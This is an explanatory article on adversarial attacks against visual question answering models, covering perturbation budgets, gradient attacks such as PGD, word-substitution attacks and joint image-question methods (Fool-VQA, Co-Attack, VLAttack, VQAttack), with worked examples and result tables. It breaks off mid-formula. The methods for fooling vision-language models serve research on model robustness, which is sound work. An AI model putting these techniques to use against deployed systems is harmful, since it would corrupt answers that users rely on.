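# Attacking visual question answering through the image and the question together, and what the iterative search costs

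## Visual question answering and small changes that alter the answer

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. For example, a model receives a photograph of a pizza and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", and has to return the number. An attacker can change the model's answer by shifting the photograph's colours too slightly for most people to notice, or by replacing a word in the question with a near-synonym. A person would still give the original answer. Each such change is called a perturbation, and a change to the image combined with one to the question is called a dual perturbation.

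### The task, the datasets and the score

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task the form that most later work uses. They had online workers write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection. They told the workers to stump a "smart robot" with questions that any human could answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question. The answers are short (89.32% are a single word), which makes automatic scoring practical.

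The score of an answer depends on how many of the ten people gave it:

score = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of annotators who gave exactly that answer. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the scoring page on the dataset's website, the evaluation code first puts everything in lower case, drops articles and turns number words into digits. It then averages the score over the ten possible ways of leaving out one annotator. Suppose three of the ten people said "8". In seven of the ten groups of nine all three remain, and the score is 1; in the other three groups only two remain, and the score is 2/3. The average is 0.9. By the same arithmetic an answer that two people gave earns 0.6, and one that four or more gave earns full marks. People themselves reach only 83.30% on this measure, in part because the match is exact: "joyful" earns nothing from an annotator who wrote "happy".

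Models could do well on the first version of the dataset while ignoring the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. To fix this, they showed workers 24 images similar to the original and asked them to pick one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQAv2, has about 1.1 million pairs of image and question, including some 214,000 in the validation set that attack papers usually draw on. A model that saw only the question, trained on the old data, fell only from 48.21% on the old validation set to 41.40% on the new one. A good share of VQAv2 answers can therefore still come from the wording alone, and on those questions perturbing the image presumably has less effect.

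TextVQA limits that approach further. For *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) collected 45,336 questions on 28,408 images that require reading text in the picture, such as "which brand are the crayons?" (crayola). The dataset keeps the ten answers per question and the same scoring method. People reach 85.01% on its validation set, while Pythia, then among the best models on VQAv2, reached 13.04%. Questions in both datasets are short, averaging 7.18 words in TextVQA and 6.29 in VQAv2. Some of those are words like "what", "is" and "the", so an attacker who wants to alter the question has only a few others to replace.

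### The models under attack

Many published attacks target pre-trained models with three encoders, which are networks that turn their input into vectors. An image encoder processes the picture, a text encoder processes the question, and a multimodal encoder combines the two. *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes five such models. Developers first train them on public pairs of images and captions, with tasks such as filling in a masked word, and then fine-tune them on VQA data. ViLT, the simplest of the five, cuts the image into patches, maps each patch to a vector with a single linear layer, and passes the patch and word vectors together through twelve transformer layers. A final layer, added only during fine-tuning, assigns a probability to every answer on a fixed list, and the model returns the most likely one. The list doesn't cover every possible answer. Singh and colleagues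 calculate that a model that chose perfectly among the 3,129 most common answers would score 88.9% on the VQAv2 validation set. ALBEF, another of the five, differs in producing its answer piece by piece through a decoder.

A large vision-language model joins an image encoder to a full language model and answers in free text. A connecting module converts the encoder's image vectors into a form the language model can process. In InstructBLIP, the main model tested in *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the encoder turns a picture into 257 vectors. A module called the Q-Former, guided by the question, condenses these to 32, which the language model receives along with the question. LLaVA uses a linear layer as its connecting module. Training all of these parts from scratch is expensive, so builders reuse public ones. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey by Dai, Ma and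 colleagues (2025), includes a table of commonly attacked models in which BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share a type of image encoder, and so do LLaVA, OpenFlamingo and Otter. An attacker who can disturb one of these encoders may therefore be able to disturb several models.

### How far an input may move

An attack without a limit on the change would be trivial, since one could replace the picture altogether. Every attack therefore has a perturbation budget. For an original image x and a perturbed image x′ the usual budget is

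‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The max norm on the left is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. On a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel rise or fall by up to eight levels. Zhang and colleagues use 8/255, and Yin and colleagues use 16/255. The perturbed image is adversarial if it stays within the budget and the model's answer to the unchanged question is no longer among the correct ones.

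For an original question q and an altered question q′ the condition is a floor on similarity:

cos(U(q′), U(q)) > τ

Here U is a sentence encoder, which maps a sentence to a single vector, and the cosine measures how close two such vectors are in direction. Yin and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice in attacks on text, and set τ to 0.95. A question is adversarial if it meets this threshold and the model answers it incorrectly.

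The image budget is exact, but the text budget relies on a proxy for meaning, which can be wrong. When Agrawal and colleagues designed the VQA score, they decided against comparing answers by word vectors because such vectors often put "left" and "right" close together. Sentence encoders work differently but may have the same problem. If an attack changes "What is on the left?" to "What is on the right?" and the similarity stays above the threshold, a model that answers the new question correctly will count as fooled.

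### One gradient step, and many

To find a harmful change inside the image budget, most attacks follow the gradient. Training a network means computing a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer, and then adjusting the network's parameters to lower it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

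x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct answer, and ∇ₓL the gradient, which shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and each value then moves by the full ε. In VQA the loss also depends on the question, which stays fixed during the step.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, to explain why shifts of a few levels can change a model's output so much. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. No input shifts by more than ε, but the total change grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because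 its effects on the sum mostly cancel out. The paper argues that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold. With a large ε of 0.25, on handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the method made one standard network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

The computation takes one forward run through the model to get the loss and one backward run to get the gradient. Together, these runs make one gradient pass, the natural unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

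Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π clips every value that has left the budget back to its edge. They start from a random point inside the budget. A single pixel value shows the mechanics. Take the settings of Zhang and colleagues, twenty steps of 2 with a budget of 8, and a value of 120, which may therefore end anywhere between 112 and 128. For simplicity let the search begin at 120 itself, and let the gradient be positive. The one-step method jumps straight to 128. PGD goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128; the fifth step proposes 130, and the clipping returns it to 128. Now suppose that by the sixth step the other pixels have moved so much that the gradient at this one has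 turned negative. The value drops to 126. Had the sign stayed positive throughout, PGD would have finished at 128, exactly where the one-step method landed with a twentieth of the gradient passes. Repetition pays off only where signs change along the way.

PGD became the standard strong attack. As evidence of its strength, Mądry and colleagues ran it on five examples from two sets of small images, starting from 100,000 random points for each example and continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. They also observed that the loss levels off after a few steps. Both findings concern small image classifiers, so for VQA models they are only a reasonable expectation.

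### Why words need another method

A pixel can go from 120 to 122. A word has no such neighbour. Inside the model each word is a vector, and one can compute a gradient for that vector, but adding a small step to the vector for "kitchen" yields a point that belongs to no word at all. The attacker has to jump to another word, and the gradient can only help to rank the places to land. If E(t) is the vector of the present word t and E(c) that of a candidate c, the swap changes the loss by roughly

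∇L · (E(c) − E(t))

The estimate is accurate close to E(t) but gets worse with distance, and the vectors of real words tend to be some way apart. A high-ranked candidate is therefore worth trying, but the attacker has to run the model on the new sentence to find out whether it works. Yin and colleagues use a variant of this idea. They add the gradient to the word's vector, rank the candidates by cosine similarity to the resulting point, and go down the list until one passes the threshold of 0.95. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) trace gradient-based text attacks back to HotFlip, which found and altered the characters that matter most to a prediction. They also describe TextFooler, which uses no gradients. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the prediction moves, and replaces the most influential words with similar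 ones.

All such rankings need a list of candidates, and many attacks on VQA get theirs from BERT-Attack, a method Li and colleagues published in 2020 that uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. In Yin and colleagues' version, the attacker splits the question into words, removes those that carry little content, and has BERT predict the K most likely words for each remaining position. Because BERT uses the rest of the sentence, its proposals usually fit the grammar and context better than neighbours from a fixed table of word vectors. However, a word can fit the context and still change the meaning. In "What colour is the cat?", "dog" fits as well as "kitten" does. The similarity threshold is meant to reject "dog" and keep "kitten", but it has the weakness already noted.

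### Access to the model, and what counts as success

Computing gradients requires access to a model's parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has this access to the victim model, the one whose answers the attack is meant to change. This is realistic only for open models. For closed models such as GPT-4V, Dai and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of attack. A query attack sends inputs to the victim, observes the outputs and adjusts the next input accordingly. A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a source model that the attacker has (many papers call it the surrogate), then applies the finished perturbation to the victim in the hope that both models fail in the same way. An attacker may also have partial access, knowing only the public image encoder inside a victim.

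Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, so comparisons across access levels need care. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues' best network, trained on perturbed images, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. BERT-Attack normally queries its victim. Yin and colleagues wanted a pure transfer test, so they sent the queries to a fine-tuned version of the source model instead, then gave the altered questions to the victim.

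The common yardstick is the attack success rate:

success rate = (correct answers that the attack makes wrong) / (answers that were correct before the attack)

The success rate is calculated only over questions the model answered correctly before the attack, so it differs from the drop in accuracy. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attack spoils 350 of those answers, the success rate is 50%, but accuracy falls by 35 points, from 70% to 35%. A perturbation can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, which raises accuracy slightly but doesn't affect the success rate.

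Papers report either success rates or VQA scores. Yin and colleagues give success rates on 6,000 VQAv2 and 1,000 TextVQA examples that all five of their victim models answered correctly before the attack. These questions are probably easier than average, so the rates may not carry over to the full datasets. Zhang and colleagues report VQA scores on a sample of 32 images with fifty questions each. When they ran PGD on the images with full access to InstructBLIP and the test questions, the model's score fell from 78.00 to 42.41, a loss of 35.59 points, or 46% of the original score. Neither figure is a success rate, because the VQA score gives partial credit and the sample includes questions that the model had missed before the attack. The drop also depends on the mix of questions. In the same test, the score fell from 94.29 to 71.13 on yes/no questions and from 66.98 to 17.56 on questions that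 don't ask for a yes, a no or a number.

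## 2018 to 2022: from attacks on one input to the first joint attack

The first attacks on VQA models changed only the image or only the question. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) started with the image in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. Later work often calls their method Fool-VQA. Researchers could already fool image classifiers, but they had found that the same images didn't fool the best object detectors. A model that locates the relevant part of a picture before answering might therefore be harder to attack.

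### Fool-VQA

Xu and colleagues had full access to two VQA models, MCB and N2NMN. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, runs every question through the same network, while N2NMN assembles a new network from small modules for each question. Both use attention, which weights each region of the image according to the question, so that the regions with the highest weights contribute most to the answer.

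The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a particular wrong answer in advance. It starts from a random point near the original image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the sum

L(target) + λ₁ · (τ − L(current answer)) + λ₂ · max(0, d − B + ε)

L is small when the model gives an answer a high probability, so the first term raises the probability of the target. The second term lowers the probability of the model's current answer and drops out once that answer is the target. The constant τ keeps this term from going negative. In the third term, d is the root-mean-square difference between the two images. With B = 20 and ε = 2, on the scale from 0 to 255, this term stays at zero until d reaches 18. Xu and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the perturbation while it is inside the budget, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack, the strongest earlier method, minimized it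 throughout. The budget is loose by later standards, since a limit of 8/255 on every pixel value keeps d at 8 or below.

Each run takes 50 to 1,000 steps, and each step requires one gradient pass. The attacker repeats the run from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

Xu and colleagues chose 100 questions that both models answered correctly and gave each a plausible wrong answer as the target. The attack produced the target every time on both models. They then tried 6,000 question-target pairs on each of five images. Depending on the image, the attack reached the target in 94.67% to 95.15% of cases on MCB and 94.25% to 96.15% on N2NMN. This larger test probably includes some easy cases, since "no" may already have been the model's answer to "Is it raining?". Carlini and Wagner's attack did almost as well, within one percentage point on every image, but it left the models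 less confident in the target.

Attention gave little protection, though the evidence for this is only a handful of heat maps. In one example, both models put most of their attention weight on a stop sign before the attack. Afterwards, they put it on a street sign and answered that the traffic sign was a one-way sign. In a larger test, Xu and colleagues attacked DenseCap, a model that draws boxes around parts of a picture and captions each one. They kept the boxes in place and attacked only the captions. For 99.65% of 5,000 pairs of image and target caption, at least one of the model's top five captions resembled the target, by a lenient measure of overlap. In one picture, DenseCap still found the plates but labelled them "a window on a building".

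The question gave more protection. When Xu and colleagues chose targets of the wrong type, such as a colour for a "how many" question, success fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. In one example, they asked MCB "What animal is next to the man?" and aimed for "partly", but the model's top answer became "yes", with a probability of only 4.2%. None of its top five answers was an animal, so an attacker who wanted any wrong answer would have succeeded. The unchanged question limited which wrong answers the attack could produce, which is a weaker defence than keeping the answer correct.

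### Aiming the noise with attention maps

If a model depends on attention, an attacker can use its attention weights to find which parts of the picture matter. *Attend and Attack* (Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, NeurIPS 2018) used this idea in an image attack on Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, a VQA model by Kazemi and Elqursh. The attacker runs the image and question through the victim model, takes its attention-weighted image features on a 14 by 14 grid, and passes them to a second network. Four layers of that network enlarge the grid into a noise pattern of 448 by 448 pixels, which the attacker adds to the picture. During training, the victim's parameters stay fixed while the second network learns to produce small noise that raises the victim's loss. Because the gradient steps happen during training, attacking a new image needs only forward runs.

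The victim model's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 33.4%. The best baseline, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, lowered it to 40.8%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered it only to 48.9%. That last result is suspiciously weak, because the same method reached its chosen targets more than 93% of the time in Xu and colleagues' large test. The two studies attacked different models, which could explain the gap, but Sharma and colleagues may also have tuned their baselines poorly.

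The attack's effect varied widely by question type. Accuracy dropped from 62.3% to 12.8% on colour questions and from 66.8% to 37.0% on yes/no questions. It changed little on counting questions, from 31.7% to 30.9%, and fell from 41.2% to 36.6% on the remaining questions. Much of the loss was on questions where the model had to choose among a few common answers.

Other attacks of the period also changed only the image. *Mimic and Fool*, which the survey *From text to multimodal* (2023) describes, targets only the network that extracts image features. It builds an image whose features match those of another image, so any model that uses the extractor should give the same answer for both. Another method in the survey uses an object detector and adds noise only to pixels outside the detected objects.

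### Adding a phrase to the question

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, attacked the same Kazemi and Elqursh model from the other side. They first measured how much each word contributed to an answer, using a method called integrated gradients. It begins with an empty question, moves the word vectors in a straight line towards the real question, and adds up the gradients along the way:

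contribution of word i = (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂wᵢ dα

Here wᵢ is the word's vector, w⁰ᵢ is the blank vector that replaces it, F is the probability of the model's answer, and α is the position along the line. The words' contributions add up to the difference in F between the real question and the empty one.

The words with the largest contributions were mostly generic, such as "what", "how" and "many", while nouns often contributed very little. The model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" and gave the same answer when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical". When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subjects of correctly answered questions with unrelated nouns such as "tweet", 75.6% of the answers stayed the same. A person would answer the altered questions differently, so these replacements are not perturbations in the sense used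 for attacks, but they do show which words an attacker can expect to have an effect.

The attack puts a harmless phrase made of high-contribution words in front of the question. "In not many words" lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, and "what is the answer to" lowered it to 31.7%. An attacker who chose among three such phrases for each question could lower it to 19%. Control phrases made of low-contribution words, such as "tell me" and "answer this", did less damage, and three of these together left accuracy at 46.9%. Any unfamiliar opening therefore does some damage, but the choice of words matters a great deal. The method also takes little work, since the same handwritten phrases work on every question.

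Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, repeated the attack on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people. He measured word contributions on one model and tried the resulting phrases on two others, which makes this an early transfer attack on VQA. His strongest prefix lowered Pythia's score from 53% to 38.16%, close to the 35.43% it scored with no question. With it, Pythia called 97% of the questions unanswerable, up from 58%. Many VizWiz questions are in fact unanswerable, so a model can fail almost completely on the others and still keep a respectable score.

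### When the other input still carries the answer

A VQA model can often guess the answer from one input. With an empty question, Kazemi and Elqursh's model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, or about 27 correct answers in a hundred. Goyal and colleagues had found that models that see only the question also do well. An attack on one input therefore has to overcome whatever evidence remains in the other.

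One example in Sharma and colleagues' paper pairs an image of a vase of roses with the question "what kind of flowers are in the vase?". Their noise changed the answer to "sunflower", while Carlini and Wagner's attack left it at "roses". The invented numbers below show how an attack can greatly weaken the evidence from one input without changing the answer. Suppose a model scores each answer by adding its evidence from the question to its evidence from the image. The question slightly favours roses because many vases in the training data held them, and the image favours roses strongly. An attacker can add noise to the image, change "vase" to "jar" in the question, or do both.

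| Attack | "roses" (question + image) | "sunflower" (question + image) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | roses |
| Image only | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | roses |
| Question only | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | roses |
| Both | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | sunflower |

The noise removes the image's evidence for roses, but the wording still favors that answer. Changing the wording alone fails because the image still shows roses. Real models combine their inputs in more complicated ways than addition, and a strong enough image attack can succeed alone, as Fool-VQA's did in 100 out of 100 cases. Changing both inputs is most useful when the budget is small or the attacker can't see the victim model's parameters.

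In *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Tang and colleagues were the first to change both the image and the question, but they did so to create extra training data. A review from the same year, *Multimodal Research in Vision and Language*, contrasts their work with attacks that manipulate a single input. According to *From text to multimodal*, they paraphrased each question by translating it into another language and back. Co-Attack, two years later, also changed both inputs, and its new element was to take the text change into account when computing the image change that followed.

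### How Co-Attack coordinates the two changes

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, noticed that two attacks that each succeed alone can fail when combined. In their opening example, adding noise to only the image makes ALBEF, a pre-trained model with three encoders, misjudge how a sentence relates to the image. Adding a separately computed change to the sentence restores the correct judgement.

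They explain this with the model's embedding, the vector in which the multimodal encoder combines image and text. Each perturbation shifts that vector. Suppose the original embedding lies at (0, 0) and the model's output changes once the embedding is more than 2.5 away. A word substitution shifts it by (3, 0), a distance of 3, which is enough. An image perturbation computed separately shifts it by (−2, 2), a distance of about 2.8, which is also enough. Together they give

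(3, 0) + (−2, 2) = (1, 2)

This point is only about 2.2 from the start, so the two changes fail together, although either alone would have worked. If the image perturbation had instead caused a shift of (2, 2), which has the same length, the result would have been (5, 2), about 5.4 from the start. The angle between the two shifts is 135 degrees in the first case and 45 degrees in the second.

Co-Attack searches for the second kind of image perturbation. It changes the text first, because a search over words can't use small gradient steps. BERT-Attack proposes up to ten replacements, and the attacker substitutes the one word that moves the embedding furthest while the image is still clean. The new text then stays fixed. Next, the attacker runs PGD on the image to raise

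D(m(x′, q′), m(x, q′)) + α · D(m(x′, q′), m(x, q))

where m is the embedding, x and q are the original image and text, x′ and q′ the perturbed ones, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first part rewards moving away from the place where the word substitution left the embedding. By itself it would accept the shift back towards the origin in the example, since (1, 2) is just as far from (3, 0) as (5, 2) is. The second part rewards distance from the original embedding, so it favours (5, 2). With α = 3, the authors' setting, and plain distance in place of D, the two endpoints score about 9.5 and 19.

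For CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder but no multimodal encoder, the attack pushes the image vector away from both its original position and the vector of the altered text.

Zhang, Yi and Sang also measured the angles between the two perturbations on ALBEF. When they computed the perturbations separately, the angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, so some pairs worked against each other. With Co-Attack, most angles fell below 90 degrees. Removing the second part of the objective weakened the attack, while any α from 1 to 5 gave similar results.

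### What Co-Attack achieved, and on which tasks

The paper covers ALBEF and TCL, which both have a multimodal encoder, and two versions of CLIP. The tasks are image-text retrieval (finding the caption that belongs to a picture, or the reverse), visual entailment (deciding whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither) and visual grounding (finding the region a phrase describes). The attack can change the image by at most 2/255, a tight limit, using ten PGD steps, and can change one word of the text.

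Visual entailment is the closest of these tasks to VQA, because the model has to choose one answer from a fixed list. The success rates show both the conflict and the benefit of coordination:

| Attack on visual entailment | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the image only | 77.30% | 72.47% |
| Image and text, computed separately | 70.57% | 66.46% |
| Co-Attack | 79.27% | 76.43% |

Adding an uncoordinated word change lowered the attack's success rate by six to seven points, which fits the explanation. But Co-Attack beat the image-only attack by just two points on ALBEF and four on TCL. Part of that gain may not be real, because the experiment used only pairs in which the picture supported the sentence. If BERT-Attack's new word changes the sentence's meaning, "contradiction" may be the correct answer and still count as a success.

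The retrieval results were more mixed. Coordination helped most on CLIP with a transformer image encoder. That model was tested on finding captions in Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, with only the top result counted. The success rate was 56.20% for the image attack, 64.00% for separate changes and 73.80% for Co-Attack. On ALBEF with captions from COCO, separate changes did slightly better than Co-Attack, at 60.54% against 58.84%, so the paper's statement that Co-Attack beats every baseline is too strong. In an earlier test on ALBEF, with an objective based on embeddings, separate changes had also beaten the image attack on visual entailment, by 52.72% to 42.28%. The two perturbations can therefore conflict, depending on the model and the objective, but the conflict doesn't always outweigh the benefit of changing both inputs.

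None of these results is for VQA. The only link to VQA is a baseline, Fool-VQA, which Zhang, Yi and Sang adapted to their own tasks. Co-Attack's VQA scores come from later papers that used it for comparison, including *VLATTACK* (2023), which tested on VQAv2, and the paper by Yin and colleagues.

Co-Attack also needs white-box access, because every image step uses the victim model's gradients. The attacker chooses the word that does the most harm next to the clean image and never revisits that choice, though another word might do more harm next to the perturbed image. Running the image search separately for all ten candidate words would take 100 gradient passes instead of ten.

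## 2023 and 2024: attacks computed on public pre-trained models

Co-Attack needs the victim model's gradients, and a company that has trained a VQA system on private data has little reason to publish its parameters. But the company often starts from a public model, such as ViLT or ALBEF. Fine-tuning changes all of that model's parameters, but an attacker can compute a perturbation on the public version and hope that the fine-tuned one still has the same weaknesses. *VLATTACK* tested this in 2023, and Yin and colleagues, much of the same team, tested it again in *VQAttack* (2024).

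In VLAttack, the victim is always a fine-tuned version of the attacker's source model, and the attacker can query it and see its answers. In VQAttack, the attacker gets no feedback, and the victim may be a different model. For example, the attacker computes a perturbation on the public TCL model and uses it against a fine-tuned ALBEF.

Image classifiers face the same threat. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) tests attacks on classifiers built from fourteen pre-trained image encoders. The attacks worked even when the attacker knew neither the encoder's training data nor the classifier's. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) also assumes that the attacker has only the public encoder, but counts an attack as successful only if it produces a particular wrong label.

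### A loss that needs no answers

An image attack on a VQA model normally raises the loss on the correct answer, but the public model usually has no VQA answer layer yet. Both attacks therefore try to change the model's internal features. They add up the cosine similarities between the features of the clean input and those of the perturbed one:

L_feature = Σ cos(f(x), f(x′)) + Σ cos(g(x, q), g(x′, q′))

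Here f is a feature vector inside the image encoder and g is one inside the multimodal encoder. The first sum runs over every image patch at every layer of the image encoder. The second runs over every layer of the multimodal encoder. In that encoder, VQAttack compares the vectors of both patches and words, while VLAttack compares only those of patches. The attacker uses PGD on the image to minimize the total. Until the attack replaces a word, q′ is the original question q.

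If the perturbation turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), the cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, but if it only stretches (1, 0) to (3, 0), the cosine stays at 1. An image of 384 by 384 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 576 patches, so an image encoder with twelve layers contributes 6,912 cosines to the sum. For the clean image, each cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. The search can't start there, so both attacks first add a little random noise.

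(The pseudo-code in *VQAttack* adds the sign of the gradient to the image, which would raise the similarity. Yin and colleagues describe the step as a minimization, so the plus sign is probably a slip.)

The loss compares the model's features with its own features for the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct answer, or even which task the victim performs. VLAttack applied the image part of the attack unchanged to OFA, a model that can also write captions. OFA's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 145.43 to 2.16. SSP, an earlier image attack that also disturbs intermediate features, lowered the score to 23.54.

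BadEncoder, another earlier attack with a cosine loss, used only the encoder's final output. Fine-tuning can change that output considerably, so VLAttack also uses all the earlier layers. In tests on VQAv2 and other datasets, attacking both encoders generally worked better than attacking either alone. On a visual reasoning task, attacking only ViLT's image encoder had little effect, which is unsurprising because nearly all of ViLT's processing happens in the multimodal encoder.

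However, the loss weights every feature equally, so a perturbation can change thousands of vectors that describe the background while barely changing the few that determine the answer.

### VLAttack: the image, then the question, then both

VLAttack runs up to forty PGD steps on the image, with the perturbation limited to 16/255. It runs the first twenty with the original question in place, then sends the perturbed image and that question to the victim model. If the answer has changed, the attack stops without altering the question.

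If the answer is still correct, the attacker returns to the clean image and changes the question instead. BERT-Attack generates versions with one word replaced. The attacker discards those whose similarity to the original is below 0.95 and sends each of the others to the victim model with the clean image. In one of the paper's examples, replacing "kid" with "child" leaves the answer unchanged. Replacing "small" with "cute" then changes it, and the attack stops.

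The attacker combines the two inputs only if both of these stages fail. The surviving questions are now candidates for the combination, and the attacker ranks them by similarity to the original, keeping at most twenty. The twenty remaining image steps are split evenly, so that with K candidates each gets

⌊20 / K⌋ steps

where the brackets mean rounding down. For each candidate, the attacker queries the victim with the current image, runs the allotted steps with that candidate in the loss, and queries again. The next candidate starts from the image that the previous one left behind. In a published example about the material of a table, each candidate gets six steps. That fits a list of three, with two steps left over. A list of eleven would get one step each and leave nine unused. If no candidate passes the similarity threshold, all twenty steps go to the image.

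This order keeps the changes small, since many examples need a change to only one input. It also gives the attacker many attempts, only one of which has to succeed. With twenty candidates, the attack can use one query in the first stage, twenty in the second and forty in the third, not counting any that BERT-Attack needs to choose which words to replace.

### How VLAttack performed on VQA

The team tested four models on 5,000 VQAv2 examples that the victim had answered correctly. The table gives attack success rates. Its "best earlier image attack" is SSP for ViLT and BLIP. For Unitab and OFA it is FDA, which also attacks intermediate features.

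| Victim | Best earlier image attack | BERT-Attack | Co-Attack | VLAttack's image attack alone | Full VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 50.36% | 17.24% | 35.13% | 65.20% | 78.05% |
| BLIP | 11.84% | 21.04% | 14.24% | 25.04% | 48.78% |
| Unitab | 41.80% | 14.20% | 33.87% | 48.40% | 62.20% |
| OFA | 40.02% | 10.22% | 51.16% | 54.05% | 78.82% |

VLAttack's image attack beats Co-Attack on all four models without changing the question. It outperforms the best earlier image attack by 6.6 to 14.8 points, which shows how much the choice of loss matters. The rest of VLAttack, which consists of changes to the question, joint updates and repeated queries, adds another 12.9 to 24.8 points.

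On OFA, the third stage, which combines both inputs, contributes to the attack's success. The image and text attacks of the first two stages could together succeed on at most 54.05 + 10.22 = 64.27% of the examples, and only if no example was vulnerable to both. The full attack reached 78.82%, so at least 14 points must come from the combination, provided that the separate runs used the same settings as the stages. The same calculation for ViLT gives 82.44%, more than the full attack achieved, so it can't show whether the third stage helped there.

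Ablations, which remove parts of the attack, help to explain the gain. On both OFA and Unitab, following the image attack with a text attack worked better than the image attack alone. Pairing the finished image with each candidate question and querying the victim model worked better still, even though the image and text changes are not coordinated. The full method, which also updates the image for each candidate, did best. Repeated attempts therefore account for part of the improvement, and updating the image and text together adds to it.

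The team also varied the number of steps on ViLT. With half the steps reserved for the combined stage, success rose sharply when the total went from ten to twenty, and it peaked at forty. With the total fixed at forty, success was highest when the attacker spent only five steps on the image before turning to the question, but the team chose twenty image steps because a shorter first stage leads to more altered questions. Replacing plain PGD with either of two more elaborate gradient methods barely changed full VLAttack's success rate on ViLT, which was 78.05% with PGD and 78.77% and 78.07% with the alternatives.

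An attack counted as a success in these tests doesn't always produce a wrong answer. The team showed online workers 650 of the original images and questions, along with the answers ViLT gave after the attack. Three workers judged each answer, and the majority decided. They called 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong after VLAttack and 179 (28%) after SSP, little more than half the automatic success rates of 78.05% and 50.36%. The rates probably differ because the automatic check accepts only the highest-scoring human answer, so a switch from "sofa" to "couch" would count as a success. Because the workers saw the original questions, the study doesn't show whether the altered questions kept their meaning.

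### One iteration of VQAttack

VQAttack can't query the victim, so it computes the attack entirely on the source model. Each of its twenty iterations begins with a feature step, in which the attacker takes one PGD step on the image to lower L_feature for the current question.

The next step attacks the answer. Many pre-trained models can't answer questions yet but can already fill in a masked word, and Yin and colleagues use that ability. They have ChatGPT combine the question and a correct answer into a statement, with instructions that the answer must appear and that the output should contain nothing else. For the question "What room is this?" and the answer "kitchen", the result might be "This room is a kitchen". The attacker masks "kitchen" and computes how likely the source model is to restore it when it also receives the image. The loss is

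L_answer = Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(zᵢⱼ | masked sentence i, x′)

where i runs over the correct answers, j runs over the pieces of each answer, and zᵢⱼ is the piece that the model should restore. The attacker changes the image to lower this sum. If the probability of "kitchen" drops from 0.8 to 0.1, its logarithm falls from about −0.22 to −2.30.

Unlike the feature step, this step requires the correct answers, which an attacker can find fairly easily by looking at the picture. Including every accepted answer also helps, because otherwise the perturbation could lower the probability of "sofa" and raise that of "couch". The attack also needs a source model with a layer for filling in masked words, and the language model has to write a new sentence whenever the question changes.

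Every few iterations, the attacker adds a joint step. It uses the loss

L_joint = L_feature + Σ cos(h(q), h(q′))

where h is a feature vector inside the text encoder. The attacker takes another image step to lower this loss. It then uses the gradient to rank BERT's candidates and tries to replace every informative word, meaning every word other than "what", "is" and the like, as far as the similarity threshold allows.

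One joint step of VQAttack can therefore change several words, whereas VLAttack and the original Co-Attack change only one. However, the similarity threshold may still reject a second or third replacement because questions are so short.

### Why the question changes only at intervals

The joint step takes place at iteration m when

m mod ⌊M / (w + 1)⌋ = 0

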